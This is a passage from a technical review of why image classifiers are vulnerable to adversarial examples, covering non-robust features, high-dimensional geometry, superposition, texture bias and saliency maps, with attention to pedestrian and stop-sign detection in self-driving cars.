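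An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 moves every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Each feature's mean becomes 0.03y − 0.06y = −0.03y, and their average predicts the label correctly only 0.13% of the time. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out in the average and leave its accuracy at 99.9%.

| What the classifier uses | Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
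|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| The average of 10,000 weak features, rescaled to variance 1 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

All of these features are informative. Whether the weak ones are unintended depends on what the designers wanted. A classifier that used only the strong feature would withstand the attack, but it would get 5% of ordinary inputs wrong instead of 0.13%. If nobody attacks the car, an engineer might reasonably prefer the vulnerable classifier. That choice becomes dangerous if some natural change also shifts the weak features together. If +1 stands for "pedestrian" and a new lens lowered every weak feature by 0.06, the classifier would miss almost every pedestrian. We cannot infer from the model how likely such a shift is.

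Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict within their model. For example, if the strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, a classifier with 99% accuracy can follow it on at most a fifth of those inputs, because that already accounts for its 1% of errors. It must follow the weak features on the rest. An attack that makes the weak features contradict a correct strong feature produces inputs that look just like ordinary inputs of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the misleading weak features on at least four-fifths of these inputs, and is right on at most 19% of all attacked inputs. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

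The model makes two assumptions that road images may not satisfy. One is that the weak features err independently. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and its accuracy would fall from 99.9% to about 62%. In a street scene, light and weather affect thousands of pixel values at once, so a network could gain much less from pooling weak features than the model suggests, unless it can separate the signal from the shared disturbance.

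The other assumption is that no robust feature is accurate enough alone. Drivers read a nearby stop sign almost without error, which suggests that robust features suffice for that task. Tsipras and colleagues argue that a network may still rely on non-robust features even when a perfect robust classifier exists, because ordinary training doesn't discourage it. A conflict between robustness and accuracy seems more plausible for a distant pedestrian at night, whom people also miss and whom a network could avoid hitting by using weak signals.

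As a partial check on real data, they trained linear classifiers on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while the robust one gave those pixels no weight. They add that when training data are limited, some brittle features may come from noise and so be uninformative.

### The geometry of high dimensions

Other theorists attribute vulnerability to where a classifier's errors lie, whatever features it uses. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies the artificial task of deciding whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. In the main experiments, the spheres had 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that moved points along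 the inner sphere, keeping their true label the same, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The explanation lies in the shape of a high-dimensional sphere. A coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has a typical size of only 1/√n, or about 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to any given equator. To keep errors as far as possible from other points, a classifier would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. But a cap that contains 1% of the surface already begins about 2.3 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error can be at most of the order of

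Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the error rate on the inner sphere and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 500 dimensions this gives roughly 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at one in a million. Ten thousand times fewer errors only double the distance.

The theorem applies to any set of errors, whatever caused them. A classifier with perfectly chosen features would have the same limit if its errors came from a few faulty training labels. So on this dataset, an adversarial example alone is not enough to infer that a classifier learned a wrong feature.

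The same paper nevertheless contains a clear case of incorrect relevance. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that squares each coordinate zᵢ of the (rotated) input, multiplies it by a learned weight αᵢ, adds up the results and classifies the point as "outer sphere" if the sum exceeds 1. The correct relevance is known, because this network is perfect exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights lay outside this range, but the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. On practically every random point, the weights that were too large and those that were too small cancelled out, but an attacker could cause an error by moving a point towards the coordinates whose weights were too large. Even a network that started with correct weights acquired adversarial examples within 1,000 training steps, because training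 reduced its average loss but made the worst case worse.

A model can avoid this vulnerability on the spheres, however. With unlimited training data, the simpler network found correct weights and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) instead uses features derived from the distances between points, and reaches nearly perfect robust accuracy. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a threshold between these values distinguishes the two spheres.

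Road images are not spread evenly over a sphere. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to classes that follow normal distributions, but street scenes are far from that too. Gilmer and colleagues found that geometry alone did not explain how close errors were to the digits in MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average L₂ distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. With that error rate, its errors could have been about five times as far away, so their position depended on what the network had learned. The digits vary mostly along a few directions. Road images probably resemble them more than they resemble a sphere, because they have sky above, asphalt below and neighbouring pixels that look alike.

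### Does the geometry apply to images?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a bound for images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. With a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

a random image of this class is either misclassified already or changes its label within an L₂ distance of ε. U is the highest probability density of the class. It equals 1 if the images of the class fill the space evenly, like pure pixel noise. For such noise and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

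Real photographs are much more concentrated. Suppose the rest of the image narrows each of the 150,528 values in a colour image to half its range. The class then fills only 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the space, U is at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. That is a typical change of 85 brightness levels per value, which anyone would notice. Attacks on real classifiers succeed with changes of a single level, so this theorem does not explain them. The theorem also counts every change of label as adversarial, even if the altered image does show something else, which is a serious possibility at 85 levels.

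Shafahi and colleagues say that nobody knows the exact distribution of real images, and they consider the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed. Their experiments suggest that the variety of images matters more than their size. Enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels does not change the fundamental limit, because doubling the width doubles both the length of the image vector and the L₂ change needed to fool every classifier. Ordinary training still produced more vulnerable classifiers for the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects. Both had about 3,100 values per image, but the photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training. A sharper camera therefore need not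 make a car's perception fundamentally more vulnerable. But street scenes are at least as varied as CIFAR-10, so there is reason to expect tighter limits for them than for digits.

A classifier can avoid the bound by answering "don't know", since the theorem assumes that it labels every possible image. This helps little in driving. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could then push images into the "don't know" class, and a detector that reports nothing where a pedestrian stands fails more dangerously than one that mistakes her for a cyclist.

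### Superposition

A third explanation concerns how networks store features. In this research, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store more features if their directions are only nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition. This works well as long as features are sparse, meaning only a few are active in any one image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that superposition is connected to adversarial examples.

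The overlap makes features interfere. When a later layer reads feature j from the activations, it receives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction. Suppose the "stop sign" direction has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features, such as brickwork or foliage. An ordinary photograph might fully activate three of them, adding 0.15 to the reading, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 100 at a strength of only 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real stop sign would.

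Each feature in this example could be informative and intended. The problem is the connection between them, which lets brickwork contribute slightly to the decision about stop signs. This counts as incorrect relevance in Burton and colleagues' sense, but it results from limited space and would remain even if the designers had chosen every feature themselves.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) later tested this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, they could test only whether robustness affects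 superposition, because nobody has a method for controlling superposition directly in such a network. They could not measure superposition directly either, so they measured how well a second network, trained to break activations down into sparse features, could reconstruct the activations. The reconstructions were better for the more robust versions of ResNet18, which fits the theory but is indirect evidence.

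Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more specific prediction. For a small linear network, they calculated from the overlaps between features which change to the input should be most harmful, then let PGD search for one. The two changes had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, while random changes scored 0. Attacks built for one network also worked better on another when the two arranged their features more similarly, with the success rate rising from 5% to 98%. Attacks on larger image classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, also showed the predicted structure, though most of these classifiers had an artificially narrow layer before the output to make superposition easier to control. They conclude that superposition is sufficient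 for vulnerability but not necessary.

The theory applies to driving only if two conditions hold. First, the network must have more features than activations, which Stevinson and colleagues argue is normal in widely used networks. Their clearest example is a classifier that reads 1,000 classes from 512 activations. A traffic detector may have only a few dozen classes, so its last layer need not have more features than activations, although earlier layers may. Second, the features must be sparse, but a busy junction contains many objects at once. This could make interference stronger even without an attacker, or training on such scenes could lead the network to pack its features less densely. None of the experiments above used a driving network, so they don't show which happens.

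### What the cited source supports

Goodfellow and colleagues, the source that Burton and colleagues cite, mainly argue that networks respond too linearly, but parts of their paper concern relevance. They note that digital cameras discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over smaller changes. A network that does so treats as relevant something its designers would consider meaningless. They also compare a linear model to "accidental steganography" because it responds to whichever signal best matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

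Their most direct evidence comes from a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Each weight in such a classifier gives the relevance of one pixel, so the weights are easy to inspect. The classifier misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of adversarial ones at ε = 0.25. The most harmful pattern consists of the signs of the weights, and people could not easily recognise it as related to 3s and 7s. The evidence for deep networks is less direct. Adversarial training made one network's weights more localised and easier to interpret, and its error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, so it evidently did not need its original weights to do well. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy only when there are few training images, and reduces it as the training set grows.

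These results support the 2017 claim if "incorrect" means unintended. They do little to support the idea that the features are uninformative, because chance patterns would differ between subsets of the training data and are unlikely to produce the similar weights that Goodfellow and colleagues use to explain transfer. Gilmer and colleagues could trace wrong outputs on the spheres to wrong weights because they knew the correct range for every weight. Nobody knows these ranges for a pedestrian detector, so an engineer who finds an adversarial example still needs experiments to show which features the network relied on.

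## Experiments on the features networks rely on

Ilyas and colleagues tested their theory of non-robust features by changing the training images while keeping the training method the same. If a network learns whatever predicts the label, removing some features from the images should change what it learns. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a perturbation budget of 0.5 in the L₂ norm. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of such an image, this budget allows a change of about 2.3 brightness levels per value.

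### Training on images reduced to robust features

Nobody can simply delete a feature from a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network as a filter. They took one that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. Such a network should rely mostly on robust features, and the activations of its last hidden layer contain everything that its decision uses. The procedure had five steps:

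1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and record the robust network's activations for it.
2. Pick another training image at random, say of a ship, and alter its pixels in 1,000 small steps until it produces nearly the same activations as the dog.
3. Label the result "dog" and put it in a new training set.
4. Do this for every training image, then train a fresh network on the new set in the ordinary way.
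5. Test the fresh network on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

The random starting image matters because any feature that the robust network does not use still comes from the ship, which has nothing to do with the label. Learning such features therefore does not help the fresh network predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

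| Training method and images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

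A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust images withstood almost half of the weaker attacks, although its training included no adversarial examples. The control network did slightly better on ordinary images but had practically no resistance to the attacks. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the fresh network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images were not simply encoding the filter's weights.

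The fresh network was still far less robust than the network used as the filter, partly because filtered images differ from ordinary ones. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, the fresh network correctly classified 62.49% of filtered test images under the weaker attack and 48.27% of ordinary ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found less robustness when they attacked such networks with AutoAttack. With an L∞ budget of 4/255, a classifier trained on a robust dataset kept an accuracy of only 12.37%. With the least robust of three training methods that do not use labels, accuracy fell to 0.23% for one of their datasets. They conclude that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. Filtering a training set in this way, where possible, would therefore make a network somewhat harder to fool, but engineers would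 still have to address weaknesses in the network itself.

### Training on images whose labels look wrong

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They used PGD to alter each training image so that an ordinary network classified it as some other class. Then they relabelled the image with that class and trained a new network on the altered images. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In the other they always chose the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The changes were so small that the images looked the same as before, and a person would have thought the new labels were wrong.

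The fresh network could learn either of two rules from a dog labelled "frog". It could learn to call anything that looks like a dog a frog, or it could learn that the faint pattern PGD added, which the first network associates with frogs, means "frog". How it classifies an ordinary photograph of a frog shows which rule it learned. A network that relies on visible appearance will classify the photograph as "horse", because all the frogs in its training set had that label. A network that has learned the faint patterns will classify it as "frog", provided that ordinary frogs have those patterns too.

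| Training set | CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images | Nine groups of animals from ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong label always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on next-class labels scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though the visible content of every training image was paired with a wrong label. It gave the next-class label, such as "horse" for a frog, on only 16.2% of the test images.

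The result surprised many researchers, who had regarded adversarial examples as defects of individual networks. On that view, a pattern that fools one network exploits an accident of its training, and a second network would learn nothing about real frogs from it. The result makes sense if ordinary photographs of frogs also contain the pattern. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to create the altered images. A small change can't reverse the features of such a network, so the altered images should contain few useful patterns of the new class. A fresh network trained on them scored 5.8% on ordinary labels and 65.5% on shifted ones.

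The same idea offers an explanation of transfer, because networks that pick up the same faint patterns seem to share weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture.

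This is stronger evidence for Burton and colleagues' claim than a list of wrong outputs, because it shows that a network can rely on predictive features that no designer would have chosen. It doesn't show how much networks rely on them in ordinary training, where the visible features also predict the label. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) comes closer to measuring this by tracking, during training, how well networks classify images that contain only robust or only non-robust features. On handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10, ordinary training led networks to learn mainly the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed these and strengthened the robust ones.

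### The replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this work and the team's replies. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI examined whether the mislabelled images contained only non-robust features.

Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. If labels are assigned at random, half the cats are labelled "cat" and half "dog", so the feature starts out uncorrelated with the labels. The attack then moves it to 1.1 for cats labelled "cat" and to 0.9 for cats labelled "dog", which creates a faint correlation that a network can learn from. If every cat is instead labelled "dog", the attack lowers the feature only to 0.9. The value is still strongly positive, so a network that learns from this feature will associate positive values with dogs and do badly on ordinary images.

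Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With random wrong labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Goh compares this with 88%, but that figure is for the ImageNet animals. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the robust features might account for over a third of it. With next-class labels, the classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result for those labels is therefore more trustworthy than the 63.3% result, although it is lower.

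Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He suspected that PGD picks up features of the target class on its way to a wrong answer. If it is turning a dog into a plane, for instance, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks for the same task and minimised

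L(f, x′, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where f is the network under attack, fᵢ are the other ten and y is the correct label. The first term rewards changes that fool f. The second penalises any change that also misleads the other ten, as a real trace of a plane would. He then repeated the experiment with next-class labels, using an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Network trained on the examples: correct labels | Network trained on the examples: shifted labels |
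|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Both attacks almost always fool the network they target. But Nakkiran's examples rarely fool another network, and a network trained on them learns the shifted labels, as a person would. Whether an adversarial example exploits a useful feature therefore depends on how the attacker searches for the example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs".

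Nakkiran also showed how a network can become vulnerable even when the data have no non-robust features. His images were all-black or all-white squares with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule based on average brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained ResNet18 on 10,000 squares until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its answer on almost every test square. To reproduce a wrong label on one white square, the network's output must change abruptly between that square and nearly identical white squares with correct labels. After a single pass through the training data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

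A network trained on a carelessly labelled road dataset could also memorise the labelling errors. Its adversarial examples would then result from those errors rather than from a misleading feature of the street, and better labels or shorter training might remove them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to all the comments on their paper together in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They said that repairing defects in networks will not eliminate adversarial examples, because some of them come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account of transfer, because the examples that failed to fool other networks were also the ones from which networks could learn nothing useful.

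Their answer is less convincing where they argue that networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones when the two conflict, citing the 43.7% against 16.2%. In Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary PGD, the preference was reversed, at 23.7% against 40.4%. With an L₂ budget of 2.5, non-robust features were again preferred, at 33.2% against 27.3%. So which features networks prefer depends on the details of the attack, although even 23.7% is well above guessing.

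Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI suggested instead that the new network just copies the first one through its labels. He showed that networks can also learn from unaltered photographs that carry a model's mistaken labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied with the example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse in a meadow "frog". A second network trained on that label learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. They accepted that this is copying, but argued that copied features could help on new photographs only if they were useful to begin with.

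### Useful to whom?

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features are useful in any deeper sense. They point out that a meaningless mark can predict a label perfectly well if someone stamps it on every image of one class. A truly useful feature, they suggest, should also help a network that learns in some other way. They therefore built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with the method described above and used them to train networks in four ways:

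- **Supervised learning** uses the labels, as in the experiments so far.
- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture.
- **Masked image modelling** hides parts of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- **Diffusion** trains a network to restore pictures that have noise added to them.

After training, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same training method achieved on the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. At a ratio of 0.307, a method that reached 90% on the original images would have reached about 28%. For contrastive learning, the ratios were 0.791 for robust features and 0.433 for non-robust features. Adversarial examples transferred well between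 different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

This result matters less for road safety than it might seem, because pedestrian detectors usually learn from labelled boxes. Such a detector really does depend on shortcuts that work with labelled data, whether or not they are useful to a network trained in another way. But the result does weaken the idea that non-robust features are facts about pedestrians or frogs that people happen to overlook. If they were, it is hard to see why a network that learns to fill in missing parts of pictures makes so little use of them.

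Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain why a new network can learn from the mislabelled images. An attack towards "frog" would slightly activate many features whose directions overlap with the one for frogs. The altered picture would then contain faint traces of many useful features, in an odd combination that the new network could learn from. If so, the non-robust feature is not a single pattern that an engineer could find. Gorton and Lewis did not repeat the mislabelling experiment to test this explanation.

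### Texture and shape

The patterns in these experiments look like noise, which makes them hard to name. Other researchers have started with features people can name and tested which ones networks rely on. In the best-known study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The class a network predicts for such a picture shows whether it relied more on shape or texture.

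*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the details of this test. It has 1,280 pictures from 16 classes, made from 160 images that supply the shapes and 48 that supply the textures. The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = nₛ/(nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. If a network chose the shape 20 times, the texture 50 times and something else 30 times, its shape bias would be 20/70, or about 29%, although it had recognised the shape in only a fifth of the pictures.

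Geirhos and colleagues found that people followed the shape about 96% of the time. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 follow the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). But image networks don't have to prefer texture strongly. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Larger networks trained on more data also score higher. Google's ViT-22B reached 87%, according to *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023).

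The test has drawn much criticism. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes three objections. First, the "texture" in the pictures also contains colours and pieces of outline. Second, the texture fills the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it, which favours a network that collects evidence from everywhere. Third, the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on small icons of the classes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

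*Visual Anagrams* supports the second objection with a measurement. Removing texture from the background and leaving it only inside the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on stylised images had in the standard test. From the score alone, an engineer could not tell whether a network had learned to use shape better or had merely been shown less texture.

A more basic difficulty, according to *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), is that the test shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while in ordinary pictures they agree. A network that follows texture in a conflict may still hold plenty of information about shape in its earlier layers. To find out what it depends on in ordinary pictures, researchers can suppress one cue at a time and measure how far accuracy falls.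 If accuracy fell from 90% to 80% without fine texture but to 30% without the overall shape, shape would matter more, even if the network followed texture when the two conflicted.

A pedestrian in a coat with an unusual pattern or a stop sign covered in stickers is more like the images in the conflict test than like an ordinary picture. The two tests therefore measure different aspects of safety, and a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

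### Whether the same changes influence people

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* gave some reason to doubt that non-robust features are pure artefacts of neural networks, since people could often guess a computer's wrong label when asked to. If the features were pure artefacts, changes that exploit them should have no effect on human vision. Two later experiments tested whether such changes affect what people themselves see.

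In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a patterned mask that cut short further visual processing. People had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers used several networks to make the alterations, so that the changes would be likely to transfer to other systems. As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its size and contrast but destroys its relation to the picture. People made more mistakes with the adversarial pattern than with the upside-down one, so the extra mistakes did not come simply from a noisier image.

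In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of one photograph, altered towards different classes, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

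These effects are much weaker than the ones on networks. A person who slightly prefers one of two nearly identical pictures has not mistaken a vase for a cat, and the pictures still count as adversarial examples because people classify them correctly. The results do suggest that human vision is also slightly sensitive to some of the patterns networks use. If so, the network's mistake would be in how much weight it gives those patterns, which is close to what Burton and colleagues mean by incorrect relevance. Drivers often see a sign only briefly, but neither experiment used road scenes, and people in traffic can usually look again.

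### Saliency maps

Burton and colleagues proposed using saliency maps to check directly whether the features a network relies on are relevant. The simplest kind computes the gradient of an output score with respect to each pixel value, much as an attack computes the gradient of the loss, and shows pixels with a large gradient as bright.

A large gradient shows that a network's score is sensitive to a pixel, but that pixel may contribute little to the score. Suppose a network computes a score of 3a + 0.1b from two pixel values, and in one image a is 0 and b is 1. The map shows a as 30 times brighter than b, yet the whole score of 0.1 comes from b. Some methods therefore multiply the gradient by the pixel value. Others, such as Grad-CAM, use the activations of a late layer and give a coarse map of regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network,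 which produces sharp pictures that people find easy to read.

A sharp saliency map can still be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues argue that a map which explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on random labels, from which a network can learn nothing about the objects. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed much the same and looked rather like the output of an edge detector.

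A map that neatly outlines a pedestrian isn't enough to show a safety engineer that the detector uses the pedestrian, because guided backpropagation could draw the same outline for a network with random weights. Passing the checks is a minimum requirement and doesn't make a map correct.

Even a faithful map shows only which parts of an image influence the network. If it highlights the pixels on a pedestrian's coat, the detector may be using her outline, the texture of the cloth or a faint pattern of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues found, and the map will look much the same in each case. They conclude from their results that as long as a network relies on features people can't make sense of, any explanation that makes sense to people must leave something out. They add that methods that tidy up a map may hide the features the network depends on.

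### Studies with driving networks

The experiments described so far used images of animals and household objects, but a few researchers have asked similar questions about road scenes. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues at Nvidia studied PilotNet, a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Their map of the image regions that most influenced the steering highlighted lane markings, the edges of the road and other cars, which are sensible things to steer by.

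They then tested the map by changing the images. They separated the highlighted objects, with a margin around them, from the background of each image. When they shifted the highlighted objects sideways, the steering command changed nearly as much as when they shifted the entire image. Shifting the background alone had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than the map alone, because it shows how the output changes when the supposed cause changes. But everything inside the highlighted area moved together, so the test can't show whether the network used the painted line or some accidental pattern in the asphalt beside it.

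In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), Gesina Schwalbe examined how three standard networks, including the object detector Mask R-CNN, represent body parts, with pedestrian detection in mind. She trained a small additional model to locate body parts, such as a leg or an arm, from the activations of a single layer. If a simple model can do this, the layer must contain information about the body part in an accessible form. The networks represented body parts in mostly the same way whether people appeared large or small in the picture, as a designer would hope.

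A network may represent legs without relying on them to detect pedestrians. Likewise, in the work on shape and texture, a network may contain information about shape that doesn't determine its answer. To test whether a detector relies on legs, an engineer would have to change its representation of them, or the legs in the picture, and count how many pedestrians it then misses.

### From a sensitivity to a named feature

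Suppose a test engineer finds a pattern that makes a detector miss a stop sign. This shows that the detector is sensitive to that pattern on that sign. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish such sensitivity from reliance, where the network uses a feature to get ordinary inputs right. The pattern could exploit a feature that the detector relies on in ordinary traffic, or a memorised labelling error, as in Nakkiran's black and white squares.

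To help separate these possibilities, the engineer can train several more detectors on the same data, from different random starting weights, and test whether the pattern transfers to them. If it fools most of them, it probably exploits something they all learned from the data, though the test doesn't identify what. In Nakkiran's L∞ tests, examples that contained useful features fooled a new network about half the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for examples without them.

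To identify a feature that a detector relies on, an engineer needs a guess that a test can refute, for example that the detector relies on the pole beneath a stop sign. A saliency map or an adversarial attack may suggest which guess to try first. To test the guess about the pole, the engineer removes the pole from many ordinary pictures of stop signs and counts the missed detections, then removes an equally large piece of background from the same pictures instead and counts again. This comparison is essential because editing can leave traces that confuse the detector. If the detector misses many more signs without the pole than without the piece of background, it relies on the pole.

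The designers then have to decide whether that relevance is incorrect. They would probably accept a detector that needs the red octagon but object to one that needs the pole, because some stop signs hang from wires or stand on temporary trestles.

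## Whether adversarial examples arise without an attacker

A detector that relies on the pole beneath a stop sign is a hazard only where it meets stop signs without poles. Burton and colleagues conceded in 2017 that it was unclear how far adversarial examples could occur naturally. The question is difficult partly because "naturally" has several senses, and the evidence differs for each. It can mean that random noise, such as the grain in a night-time camera image, causes a network to misclassify an image; that a network misreads an unaltered photograph; or that shadow, fog, glare or dirt changes an image in much the way an attack does.

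### Random noise and the nearest error

Image classifiers make more mistakes on images with added random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples follow from these mistakes. They call the set of inputs that a network misclassifies its error set, and assume that noise never changes the correct label. A noise test then measures how much of the space around an image belongs to the error set, while an attack measures the distance from the image to the nearest point in that set.

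If the boundary of the error set is flat, one quantity determines the other. Suppose every pixel value receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the network misreads a fraction μ of the noisy copies. The L₂ distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. Noise of this strength shifts a typical pixel value by about 25 brightness levels out of 255, which is a heavy grain. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, shifts each value by only 0.15 levels.

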